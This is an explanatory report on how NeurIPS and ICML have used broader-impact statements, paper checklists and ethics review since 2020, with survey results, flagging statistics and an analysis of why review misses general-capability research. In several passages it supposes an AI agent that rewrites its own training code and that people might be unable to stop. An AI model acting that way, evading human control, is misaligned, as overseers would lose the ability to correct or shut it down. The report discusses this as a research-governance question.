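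Of those who had submitted a paper, 84% wrote the statement with only their co-authors. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than an hour. More than three-quarters believed the statement did not affect the decision on their paper. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statement, though 43% were confident that theirs was good enough.

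Some respondents said they valued the exercise because it had made them think. Others resented it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", and another called it an extra burden on overworked researchers. A third expected the statements to become a formality once people could look up earlier ones for inspiration. Yet when Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples. Authors who are unsure what a conference wants will copy what worked for someone else, so examples might also have made the statements more alike.

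The belief that nobody took the statements into account is probably the most damaging finding for anyone who hopes to build a norm this way, because people learn norms from their colleagues' reactions. Students who heard nothing about their statements would have learned that carelessness was fine and seen no sign that anybody appreciated a thoughtful statement.

### Predictions and results

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Oxford researchers Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) tried to anticipate how the NeurIPS rule might work by comparing it with older ones, such as ethics boards for research on people and funders' questions about a project's benefits. One example was a British funder that asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Few applicants mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society.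 Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said that they had felt out of their depth. The applicants who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

From such cases Prunkl and colleagues drew up a list of possible benefits and dangers. The evidence from 2020 bears on most of them:

| Possible effect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Authors spot harms early | They mostly named familiar harms |
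| People act on the warnings | No good evidence |
| Authors reflect on their work | 90% wrote something, and some valued the exercise |
| Common concerns emerge, and researchers seek outside advice | Shared themes emerged, and 16% in the survey sought help |
| Statements are of poor quality | Many were short, and they leaned towards benefits |
| Ethics comes to seem trivial | Some authors treated it as a formality |
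| Researchers resent the rule | Some did, in the survey and on social media |
| Readers feel falsely reassured | No good evidence |
| Ethics looks like an afterthought | Most in the survey spent under two hours on it |
| The community splits | The survey found 44% for the framing and 56% against |

Ashurst and colleagues checked the statements against this list and were more cautious. They found evidence of reflection and shared concerns, but also of poor quality and triviality. They thought one year with little official guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea. Ashurst worked on both papers, so this was partly a check of Ashurst's own predictions, but that probably made little difference given how mixed the results were.

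The biggest gap in the evidence is whether disclosure rules change what researchers work on. Such a rule could reduce dangerous research if writing about a danger led people to choose different projects, but none of these studies followed authors for long enough to find out. There is reason to doubt that it does, because authors write the statement after the research is finished. Prunkl and colleagues note that funders and ethics boards ask their questions much earlier, when a researcher can still change the plan. At most, a conference's question might affect an author's next project, if the author remembers it when starting.

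Prunkl and colleagues suggested several ways to make people take the statements more seriously. Conferences could publish clear standards for judging them, treat an unsatisfactory statement as a reason for rejection, encourage authors to cite good ones, or give prizes for the best. They also warned that overly detailed guidance would lead authors to write boilerplate.

### From statement to checklist

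NeurIPS chose to ask authors for less writing. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) says that the new program chairs had read feedback from authors, talked to researchers inside and outside the community, and listened to a workshop on the subject at the 2020 conference. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), written by the workshop's organisers, had said that existing research norms "have failed to address the impacts of AI research". The organisers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI.

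The chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. They also wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors and to get them thinking about these matters while writing. So they put a list of questions into the document template that every author has to use. Most of the questions were about limitations, data, code and experiments. One asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short reason. The chairs preferred a yes but said a no was sometimes fine and would not be grounds for rejection.

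Authors no longer had to write a separate section on impact. Any discussion of it had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine to make room. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could fill the ninth page with another experiment instead. The chairs' examples of negative effects were disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, and problems of fairness, privacy and security, but they did not include loss of control.

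In 2021, NeurIPS let authors choose whether to give reasons for their checklist answers. By 2024, it required them to justify every answer in a sentence or two. One question was whether the paper discussed both positive and negative effects on society. Authors who answered no or "not applicable" had to explain why their work had no effect on society or why they had not addressed it.

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells authors that they are "not required to include a section titled 'broader impacts'", but that they should still consider possible harms. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material where appropriate. NeurIPS tells reviewers in the same handbook that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, but that failing to discuss dual uses can be. A cautious author would therefore write a paragraph on impact, though one who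 had seen colleagues' papers accepted without it might not.

Language models have also created a newer problem for any rule that asks for prose, because they can write a thoughtful page about a method's risks in seconds. In 2020, such a page at least showed that somebody had spent time on it. NeurIPS allows authors to write their papers with any tools they like, as long as they take responsibility for the content, so reviewers can no longer tell from the statement whether the authors thought about the question.

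### What authors did once writing was optional

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers and their supplements for five phrases, such as "societal impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Another study found that in 2020, when authors had to include a statement, 90% wrote more than an opt-out. The two studies counted differently, and the phrase search could miss some discussions. However, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers without a match and found no discussion of impact in them. Even allowing for a large error, most authors stopped writing about impact when they no longer had to.

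The remaining statements do not look much more thorough, so what was lost when people stopped writing them was probably not just boilerplate. The median length in the main text was 113 words, compared with about 136 in 2020. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements and found that 26 proposed some way to reduce a harm. Only five described something the authors had already done about it.

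Many authors placed the danger outside their own work. They discussed malicious users in 14% of the statements, and in 18% they warned against using the method for the wrong task or in the wrong setting. Some left the problem to practitioners or future research. Others said their paper raised the same issues as everything else in their area. One paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, acknowledged that clustering can cause fairness and privacy problems but said its own work added no new ones.

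Most general-capability researchers could honestly say the same about loss of control, which would leave nobody responsible. At least one author in the 2021 sample raised a related worry without being asked about it. The author discussed AI agents whose behaviour does not match human values, and suggested using data on people's preferences to adjust and filter the agents before deployment.

### Exchanges with ethics reviewers

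Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public NeurIPS ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. An outside reader had examined each of these papers, and the authors had a reason to respond. Most reviews of rejected papers stayed private, so the sample mainly shows exchanges about papers that were accepted.

The reviewers recommended adding text in two-thirds of the reviews and removing something in only 6%. In about half, they wanted authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they wanted steps to reduce it. One reviewer told authors to drop an experiment on predicting whether people were attractive, and another asked for a dataset to be replaced.

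Authors answered 56 of the reviews, and whenever a reviewer had suggested changes, they were willing to make at least some of them. They also defended their work, pointing to its benefits in 15 replies, saying it was meant only for certain uses in 12, and correcting the reviewer in 11. This is a much better record than that of the 2020 statements, on which authors seldom received any feedback. Authors will usually engage with a specific concern if they have to reply to it before a decision is made. NeurIPS didn't check whether authors had made the promised changes unless it had made acceptance conditional on them.

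In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer said the problem applied to a whole area of research. Some concluded that the authors should not have to answer for it alone. One reviewer accepted that a type of image generator could be misused but did not think this counted against a paper improving it, since the concern was not unique to that method. Another, reviewing a paper on building larger vision models more efficiently, argued that one set of authors should not have to settle whether the field ought to use a questionable dataset. Other reviewers still asked for a fuller discussion of the problem. Both responses are reasonable, but a reviewer who raised loss of control would probably get a fuller discussion at most.

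### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML introduced an impact statement in 2024, when NeurIPS no longer required one, in almost the same words that NeurIPS had used four years earlier. ICML told authors to put the statement at the end of the paper, where it did not count towards the page limit.

ICML also supplied a statement that authors could copy word for word if their work had only the well-known effects of advancing machine learning. Authors who used it said that the goal of their paper was to advance the field and that the work had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to consider whether they had more to say, and warned that the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper for ethics review.

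In 2020, NeurIPS offered theorists a sentence stating that their work had no foreseeable consequences, a claim that a reviewer could dispute. Authors who use ICML's sentence acknowledge that there are many consequences but decline to name any. They could use it truthfully whether they had spent a week worrying about self-improving AI or had never thought about it. The ICML text suits general-capability research especially well because the stated goal of such research is to advance machine learning.

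Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the text, although a simple search of the proceedings would give a good estimate. A count for each year since 2024 would be useful, because a falling share would suggest that authors were starting to take the question more seriously. Hecht and colleagues predicted in 2018 that authors would resort to boilerplate, and thought that even this would be better than silence about harm. But they were imagining boilerplate that named the usual problems of the author's area, which ICML's text does not do.

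### Whether NeurIPS softened its rules

People who say that NeurIPS softened its approach after 2020 are right about the writing. They are mostly wrong about the rest:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about impact | Required, with an opt-out | Encouraged | Section not required, but authors should consider harms |
| Answering a checklist on it | No | Yes, with reasons optional | Yes |
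| Publishing the answers | Statement printed in the paper | Checklist optional in the final version | Checklist included in the final version |
| Rejection on ethical grounds | Possible | By the program chairs, in extreme cases | By the program chairs, in extreme cases |

The requirement to write an impact statement was the most visible part of the 2020 rule, and removing it had a large effect. But authors could meet that requirement by writing "Not applicable." An author who had to justify a "no" on the 2024 checklist was under slightly more pressure to give a reason than one who wrote that in 2020.

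Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020 and gained that power in 2021, but the 2020 call contradicts them. NeurIPS also rejected four of the 13 papers it sent to ethics advisers in 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of the promise not to reject papers because of the impact section alone. If anything, the ethics reviewers lost some formal influence in 2021, though the conference kept its power to reject. Littman had said in 2020 that a flagged paper needed the reviewers' approval, while Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote a year later that the reviewers had no authority to reject papers.

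None of these versions penalised authors for admitting to a danger, so any disapproval would have to come from peers who read the answers, as Hecht and colleagues wanted. The current rules make this possible because each accepted paper now includes its checklist, so anyone can see who dismissed the question in a sentence. There is little sign so far that hiring committees read these checklists.

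## How papers are flagged and reviewed for ethics, with the results

NeurIPS has sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers every year since 2020. Its organisers have published figures on how many papers reviewers flag, how often separate committees flag the same papers, and what happens to flagged papers.

### One paper at NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a group submits a paper about an agent that rewrites its own training code, and one reviewer worries that people might be unable to stop a more capable version. NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers in both its main track and its datasets track from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews.

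The review form offers three kinds of answer on ethics: no concerns or very minor ones, a clear major concern, or a major concern that an expert should look at. The last has eight headings, of which "safety and security" best fits work on uncontrolled superintelligence. NeurIPS tells reviewers that asking for an ethics review means the problem, if real, would justify rejection. It also asks them not to lower the paper's score before that review. So a reviewer who thinks a paper should include a paragraph on loss of control, but would publish it without one, shouldn't use the flag and can only ask for the paragraph in the ordinary review.

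The area chair can also flag the paper, and is supposed to make sure that any questionable paper is flagged. Ethics reviewers then join the group handling a flagged paper. They take up to five papers each and do most of their work from 6 to 20 July, though urgent requests can reach them until 13 August. ICML 2026 fell in the first of those weeks, so many of them were probably busy with it.

An ethics reviewer has a narrower task than an ordinary reviewer. In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS told ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim that a problem exists and to "validate or disprove" it. They could add concerns that the first reviewer had missed. They also judged whether the authors had done enough about the risk, even if some of it remained, and could suggest further steps. With the self-rewriting agent, an ethics reviewer would first have to decide whether loss of control is a valid concern,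 which Hinton and LeCun disagree about. A reviewer who thought it was might ask the authors to explain how they had isolated the agent and who could switch it off.

The authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names and can reply. They may not upload a revised paper at this stage, so they can only promise changes. The area chair's first summary is due on 22 July, two days after the main ethics period ends. A late ethics review will therefore miss that summary, but the area chair can still consider the review before the final decision.

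The program committee alone makes that decision. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the main reviews as the "sole decision-making process" and says that ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". The area chair weighs the ethics reviewers' advice along with everything else.

Few people outside the review process learn that a paper was flagged. NeurIPS does not label flagged papers publicly, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, although the ordinary reviews become public automatically. This is fair to authors, since many flags turn out to be mistaken, but it also means that a flag for loss of control is unlikely to damage an author's reputation, because few colleagues will hear of it.

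In 2015, SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, received a paper on internet censorship whose researchers had tested websites through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the program committee debated the paper at length, then took the more visible step of publishing it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. A machine learning conference could put a similar note on the paper about the self-rewriting agent, so that everyone who opened it would see the committee's disapproval. Prunkl and colleagues also warn, based on this case, that this kind of oversight works less well where a profession has not yet agreed on its norms.

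### Flags and decisions since 2020

NeurIPS sent few papers to ethics review at first. Under its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), a paper went to ethics reviewers only if a reviewer raised an ethical concern and the area chair shared it. The program chairs also limited the process to papers with strong technical reviews. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes their account that 22 ethics reviewers were available and 13 papers met the criteria.

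A year later one reviewer's flag was enough, and NeurIPS sought ethics reviews even for papers with no prospect of acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, explain that they wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. The figures for 2020 therefore count something different from the later ones:

| Year | Main-track papers flagged | Both tracks together | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
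|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | No datasets track yet | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 275 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 419 or 362 of 10,411 (4.0% or 3.5%) | 500 or 474 | Not given | Not given |
| 2023 | 395 of 12,345 (3.2%) | 502 of 13,321 (3.77%) | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | Not given | 958 of 17,491 (5.48%) | Not given | Not given |

The last two columns cover the main track. In the datasets track, which publishes collections of data and tests for AI systems, NeurIPS rejected one more paper in 2021 partly because of ethical concerns. In 2022 the ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 datasets papers and thought four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Luccioni and colleagues report that they gave area chairs written reasons and left the decision to the chairs of the track.

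Conditional acceptance has worked well. In 2020 some authors had to rewrite their broader impact statements thoroughly, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 eventually appeared, so their authors presumably did what the chairs asked. A conference could do the same with the self-rewriting agent, for example by requiring the authors to document how they contained it or to leave out part of the code.

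The one main-track paper rejected over ethics in 2021 was turned down at least partly because the program chairs and ethics chairs concluded that the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due. By that standard, what happens to a paper on self-improvement depends heavily on what the ethics reviewers request. Authors can add a paragraph on loss of control in an afternoon, but they could not show within a few weeks that later systems built with the method will stay under control.

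NeurIPS seems to have become more lenient after its first year of ethics review. In 2020, it rejected four of 13 flagged papers on ethical grounds. In 2021, it accepted about 16% of flagged papers, or roughly 42, and rejected one on ethical grounds that might otherwise have been accepted. Part of the difference is that an area chair had already agreed with each of the 2020 flags, so those cases were probably more serious. Nobody outside the committee can check this, because the program chairs did not explain the four rejections. According to the Computational Complexity post, there could be legitimate reasons for them, but there is a fine line between that and rejecting papers because one dislikes their research questions. People would raise the same objection, much more loudly, if a conference rejected research on superintelligence without giving detailed reasons.

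A flag might also hurt a paper's chances without a formal rejection. In 2021, 42 flagged papers were accepted, whereas about 68 would have been at the 25.6% acceptance rate for all submissions. Authors also withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. But these gaps are weak evidence of the flag's effect, since some reviewers flagged papers simply because they thought them poor. At most, flags kept out about 25 of the more than 9,000 submissions.

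### Conflicting accounts of 2020 and 2022

The NeurIPS chairs of successive years disagree about how many papers reviewers flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the ethics review that year, give 419 for the main track and 81 for the datasets track. A year later, their successors gave 362 and 112 for 2022, in a table headed "preliminary", and did not explain the change. The two teams may have counted at different stages of the process. Removing mistaken flags would not account for the difference, because taking out the 103 main-track papers in which Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent problem would leave 316, and the datasets figure went up.

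The 2023 chairs reported an increase from 474 flagged papers to 502, but by the earlier count the total had already been 500. Either way, the share of submissions that were flagged fell in 2023 because the conference had grown. The chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but it could equally mean that reviewers were flagging less carefully. The jump to 5.48% in 2024 makes the chairs' explanation harder to believe.

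The other conflict is over Liu and colleagues' mistaken statement that in 2020 a paper could not be rejected on ethical grounds alone. They probably confused two neighbouring questions on that year's review form. One was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and NeurIPS had said that a failure to do so could not be the sole reason for rejection. The other was whether the research itself raised ethical concerns, and a yes could lead to an ethics review and then to rejection. A weak broader impact statement could still hold up a paper that reached the ethics reviewers, and some authors had to rewrite theirs.

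In 2022, after two years in which NeurIPS had rejected papers on ethical grounds, someone asked on OpenReview whether ethical issues alone could be a reason to reject a technically sound paper. The ethics chairs put the question on the agenda of a public discussion instead of answering it. In 2023 NeurIPS said that only area chairs could make such decisions. Under the 2026 handbook, the program chairs make them. A conference that adopted a rule on superintelligence would first have to settle who can reject a paper for breaking it, because an area chair who is unsure of that authority will probably let the paper through.

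### Two committees and the same 882 papers

In 2021 NeurIPS gave the same 882 submissions to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 of the papers for ethics and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882), and an overlap of three or more would happen about 2% of the time. So the committees were responding to something in the papers, but each missed nearly every paper the other flagged.

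Biologists' method for counting the fish in a pond can also estimate how many papers both committees missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the pond must hold many that they have never caught. The first committee flagged three of the 22 papers that the second committee flagged, or 13.6%. If it flagged the same share of all the papers that deserved a flag, its own 23 papers were 13.6% of the total, which makes the total 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169. The second committee's 22 papers would then be about 13% of the total.

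This estimate assumes that the committees worked independently, that every paper deserving a flag was equally likely to get one, and that the flags were correct. The second assumption is certainly false, since a paper on face recognition attracts more attention than one with a licensing problem buried in an appendix. Both committees are more likely to flag conspicuous papers, which makes their lists overlap more. This alone would put the true total above 169, and the committees would have missed more papers than estimated.

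The third assumption matters most, because many flags were mistaken, and mistakes push the estimate up. Two ethics reviewers read most of the flagged papers in 2021. From the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of these papers, and at least one saw none in 61%. Taking out those shares of each committee's flags, and supposing that the three shared flags were all correct, gives much lower totals:

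| Flags treated as mistaken | Papers deserving a flag | Share each committee found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | About 13% |
| 35% | 71 | About 20% |
| 61% | 26 | About 34% |

The estimate of 169 is also rough because it is based on an overlap of only three papers. Even if all the flags were correct, chance alone would allow totals from about 60 to about 800. But it is hard to find reasonable assumptions under which a committee caught most of the papers it should have.

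If reviewers applied a ban on some kind of superintelligence research equally well, they would miss between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the papers that broke it. Authors whose papers they caught could point to several similar papers in the same conference programme, and would blame their rejection on bad luck. Reviewers might do better with a precise rule than with the broad list of concerns they had in 2021, though it would help more with papers on weapons than with papers on training methods.

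The two committees were typical. Of all the papers flagged in 2021, 97% had a single flag, and only eight were flagged by more than one reviewer. One reviewer with good evidence would be enough under an undisputed rule, such as the one against plagiarism, but a reviewer worried about superintelligence would have to persuade colleagues who had read the same paper and seen nothing wrong.

### Mistaken flags

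Some reviewers in 2021 flagged papers because they didn't like them, for example when the authors had presented their results badly. Others reported plagiarism because NeurIPS had mistakenly listed it on the form, although ethics reviewers do not handle it.

In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing any category of concern, and the form gave them no space to explain what was wrong. The ethics chairs read all 115 and found an apparent problem in only 12. They found no apparent problem in 50 of the 81 flagged datasets papers.

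In 2023, NeurIPS began requiring reviewers to choose at least one category when they flagged a paper. By the 2023 chairs' count, the number of categories marked on flagged main-track papers doubled, from 295 to 588, while the number of flagged papers grew by only 9%, from 362 to 395. The chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged discrimination and bias at nearly triple the previous year's rate, but this overstates the rise because they divided the 2023 figures by the previous year's total of 362. Using 395 instead, the share of flagged papers marked for discrimination rose from 13% to 31%. Some of that increase must come from reviewers who would have left the categories blank a year earlier.

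What reviewers report therefore depends a good deal on the questions on the form. If NeurIPS added a box for loss of control, some reviewers would tick it, including a few who had never considered the subject. Many of those ticks would be wrong. Mistaken flags do little harm now because the process is private and mostly leads to advice. If a flag implied that the authors were endangering everyone, a reviewer who disliked a rival's paper could use one to do serious harm, and conferences would need to ask for reasons and penalise abuse.

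### Disagreement among ethics reviewers

Ethics reviewers agree more than ordinary reviewers do when deciding what to flag. Of the 202 papers that received two ethics reviews in 2021, both reviewers saw an issue in about 79, both saw none in about 71, and they disagreed on the other 52. They therefore agreed on about three in four papers, compared with the half expected if each had tossed a coin.

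The ethics reviewers disagreed more about what the authors had done. For about 35% of the papers, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately. A rule that requires authors to discuss loss of control would depend on this judgement. One reviewer might accept two sentences about shutting the agent down, and another might want two pages. Bengio and colleagues suggested better guidance, but specific questions about the agent would help more, since reviewers can hardly disagree about whether a paper answers them.

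Prunkl and colleagues point out that the boards that approve research on people also vary widely in their decisions, even though their question is much narrower. They cite surveys in which most researchers still consider those boards useful and necessary. A conference could likewise tolerate some inconsistency if its members thought the rule worthwhile.

Authors answered only 31% of the 452 ethics reviews written in 2021, probably because many had given up on their papers by then. They answered more than half of the public reviews, which Liu and colleagues studied, so the published exchanges make the ethics reviewers look more influential than they were. Authors seem to respond to a request to consider a danger mainly when their paper still has a chance of acceptance.

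### Searching for the papers that reviewers missed

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for words connected with common ethical problems. They found papers that no reviewer had flagged, some using datasets their creators had withdrawn and others on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Luccioni and colleagues repeated the search in 2022 with terms such as "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear problems. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs search systematically and early, so that the process would not depend on reviewers noticing problems.

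A search works very well for a withdrawn dataset, because authors have to name the data they used. It would work less well for superintelligence. Searching for "superintelligence" or "shutdown" would turn up many papers on preventing a loss of control, and "self-improving" would turn up many harmless papers. Authors who wanted to avoid attention could also call self-improvement "iterative refinement".

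Instead of searching for a word, the chairs could have a language model check whether the system in each submission changed its own code or training, and pass the likely cases to a person. This might be the most promising way to make a rule on self-improvement consistent, since one model would apply the same standard to all 30,709 submissions. NeurIPS has been cautious so far. For 2026 it planned an experiment letting reviewers use a model it supplied on only some of their papers. A model would make mistakes, and authors could learn to word their papers to avoid being flagged, so people would still have to check the papers it flagged.

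There may not be enough ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2024) had 377 for its 958 flagged papers. With two reviewers per paper, as in 2021, each would have had slightly more than the five papers that NeurIPS asks anyone to take. If reviewers flagged papers at the same rate in 2026, the main track alone would have needed more than 670 ethics reviewers. A rule that sent one submission in ten to ethics review because of loss of control would require about 1,200 more. Chairs can reduce the load by sifting the flags first. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), only 75 of the 391 papers flagged at that language-processing conference needed a full ethics review.

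The ethics reviewers would also need to know the subject. In 2021, reviewers flagged 34 papers for discrimination and bias, and 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in it. They flagged 28 for legal compliance, which only 13 ethics reviewers knew about. NeurIPS finds many of its ethics reviewers by asking for volunteers, so people who worry about superintelligence could fill the gap by signing up. Authors would then complain that campaigners were judging their work, and area chairs who agreed could ignore the ethics reviewers' advice, since ethics reviewers have no vote.

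## Why review catches harmful applications and misses general capability

Most reviewers could tell from its title that a paper is about tracking people through a crowd, and conference rules give them several reasons to send it to ethics review. The rules help them much less with a new way of training neural networks, although people might use it in thousands of systems. NeurIPS even tells researchers who submit such a method that they need not discuss some of its effects.

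### What the forms ask about

ICML has no ethics flag for work that makes AI more capable in general, and the NeurIPS chairs used search terms such as "facial recognition" to find missed papers. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) describe the same imbalance in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*. They say critics had been examining practical applications for a decade, while concern about research itself was still growing.

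Unlike ICML, NeurIPS has no exemption for speculative risks in its Code, but its paper checklist comes close to one. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research "not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments". Their authors should point out any "direct path" to a negative application. For example, someone who improves the quality of generated images can reasonably mention deepfakes, but someone with a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks does not need to mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

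NeurIPS also asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. A training method that works as intended makes AI more capable, so a reviewer could argue that authors should discuss where this might lead. But the example of the optimizer suggests that NeurIPS considers such effects too remote to require discussion.

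NeurIPS lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the remedies authors might propose for negative effects. That makes sense if the problem is that only rich companies can afford AI, but someone who fears superintelligence would see more efficient training as part of the danger.

The checklist's question on safeguards doesn't help much either, because it is about releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors who publish a training method without a model can answer "not applicable". The question on computing resources might be more useful. Authors have to report the computing power behind each experiment, estimate the total, and say whether failed or preliminary experiments added to it. NeurIPS asks for this so that others can reproduce the work, but reviewers could also use it to find the largest projects.

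### The case for letting each paper through

Reviewers who ignore general capability have an argument on their side:

1. The paper makes AI only slightly more capable.
2. Nobody can name a person whom it will harm.
3. The same result has good uses.
4. If these authors had not found it, someone else soon would have.

Therefore, a reviewer has no ethical reason to hold the paper up.

Most of this is also true of an ordinary face recognition paper. It may raise accuracy by half a percentage point, it could help find missing children, and several other groups are probably working on the same idea. Reviewers flag it anyway because they can easily imagine a government using it against protesters. They probably treat general capability papers differently mostly because those papers have no identifiable victim. The argument that each paper contributes only a little is harder to answer.

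### A hundred gains of 5%

Suppose 100 groups each publish a method that raises training efficiency by 5%, so that a company gets 5% more out of the same computing power. Suppose also that the methods are independent, meaning that each helps just as much when the company already uses the others. The gains then multiply:

1.05^100 ≈ 131

If a company combined 100 methods, each from a different paper and each making training 5% more efficient, it could train models as if it had 131 times as much computing power. The total is this large because the gains multiply, whereas adding them would suggest six times. Fifteen of the methods would be enough to double efficiency. All 100 papers would make up little more than 1% of the main track at NeurIPS 2026, and none of them would look dangerous to its reviewers.

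Real methods are not fully independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total efficiency gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. Two methods may partly solve the same problem, such as unstable training, so the second adds less.

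On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the prediction. If the 100 methods overlapped to the same degree, their total gain would fall from 131 times to about 26 times. This is a rough guess, because a hundred methods have many more ways to overlap than the few in the experiment. But 26 times is still a large gain from papers that each looked harmless.

Papers also differ greatly in importance, which the example ignores. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain. When they extrapolated to the computing power that notable models typically used by 2023, two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. These were the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better way of dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training data. NeurIPS published the main papers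 on both, in 2017 and 2022.

A few papers add a great deal to general capability, but reviewers would have had trouble picking them out. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer mainly as a better system for translation. The Transformer's advantage over the older design also grows with scale. In experiments, it needed about an eighth as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. These results come from very small models, so the figures for large ones are uncertain.

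A competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible better shows how small gains add up. Each new record builds on the previous ones, so the combined gain already accounts for any overlap between methods. Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that most records in the medium-sized track beat the previous one by a modest factor. In the small track, contestants have cut the computing needed to about a thirtieth of what a recipe modelled on GPT-2 (2019) required. Some of their tricks probably won't work on larger models.

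Nobody knows exactly how fast the whole field is improving. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, and gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between two and 50. Ho includes gains from better training data and from the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier estimate, covers only the first and longest stage of training and finds that the requirement halves about every eight months. The last column below shows how long the field takes to improve by 5% at each rate:

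| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to gain 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, including better data | 10× | 8 days |
| Epoch AI, earlier | First stage of training | 2.8× | 17 days |
| Gundlach | A small model with fixed data | 1.6× | 38 days |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

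Keeping one typical paper out of a conference would therefore delay progress by a few weeks at most, even if nobody ever rediscovered its method. A reviewer can correctly call that paper's contribution negligible, but it would be wrong to conclude that the whole class of papers is negligible too. Reviewers who judge each paper separately will let all 100 through.

### Victims, good uses and rivals

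Conferences already ask about some harms that have no identifiable victim. NeurIPS expects authors to consider the environment, although nobody can identify the people harmed by one training run's emissions. Loss of control could likewise affect everyone without giving any particular person grounds to complain about a paper. Researchers can measure the electricity they use, but they have no agreed way to measure how much a training method increases the risk of losing control.

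Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a disaster. They point out that accidents in complex systems often have many indirect causes, such as competition or a poor safety culture. They were defending safety research whose benefits are indirect, but research can also add to a danger indirectly. If they are right, the "direct path" in the NeurIPS checklist is a poor test for general-capability research.

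General methods have good uses. A more efficient training method can save energy and let a university do experiments that only companies could afford before. It can also let those companies train more capable models on the same budget. The good uses are a reason to weigh benefits against risks, and they make an outright ban hard to justify, but they don't show that the risks are too small to mention.

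The claim that someone else would soon find the result is often right, because many people work on the same problems. This matters a lot to a researcher deciding whether to give up a project alone. It matters less to a profession, because a norm would also apply to rivals and would fail only to the extent that they ignored it. The claim also weakens the authors' own case, since if others would soon find the result, their work brings its benefits forward by only a short time. NeurIPS did not accept this excuse for weapons, although other people will surely invent deadlier ones.

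### Risk sheets

As a remedy, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a questionnaire called an x-risk sheet, designed for safety researchers to fill in for their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's long-term future. The sheet has 15 questions, seven that need written answers and eight with a box to tick.

In the first part, authors explain how their work could make advanced AI safer. They name the dangers it would reduce, directly or indirectly, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent many deaths. The boxes in this part are for weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong assumptions or a method that companies would avoid because it makes their products worse.

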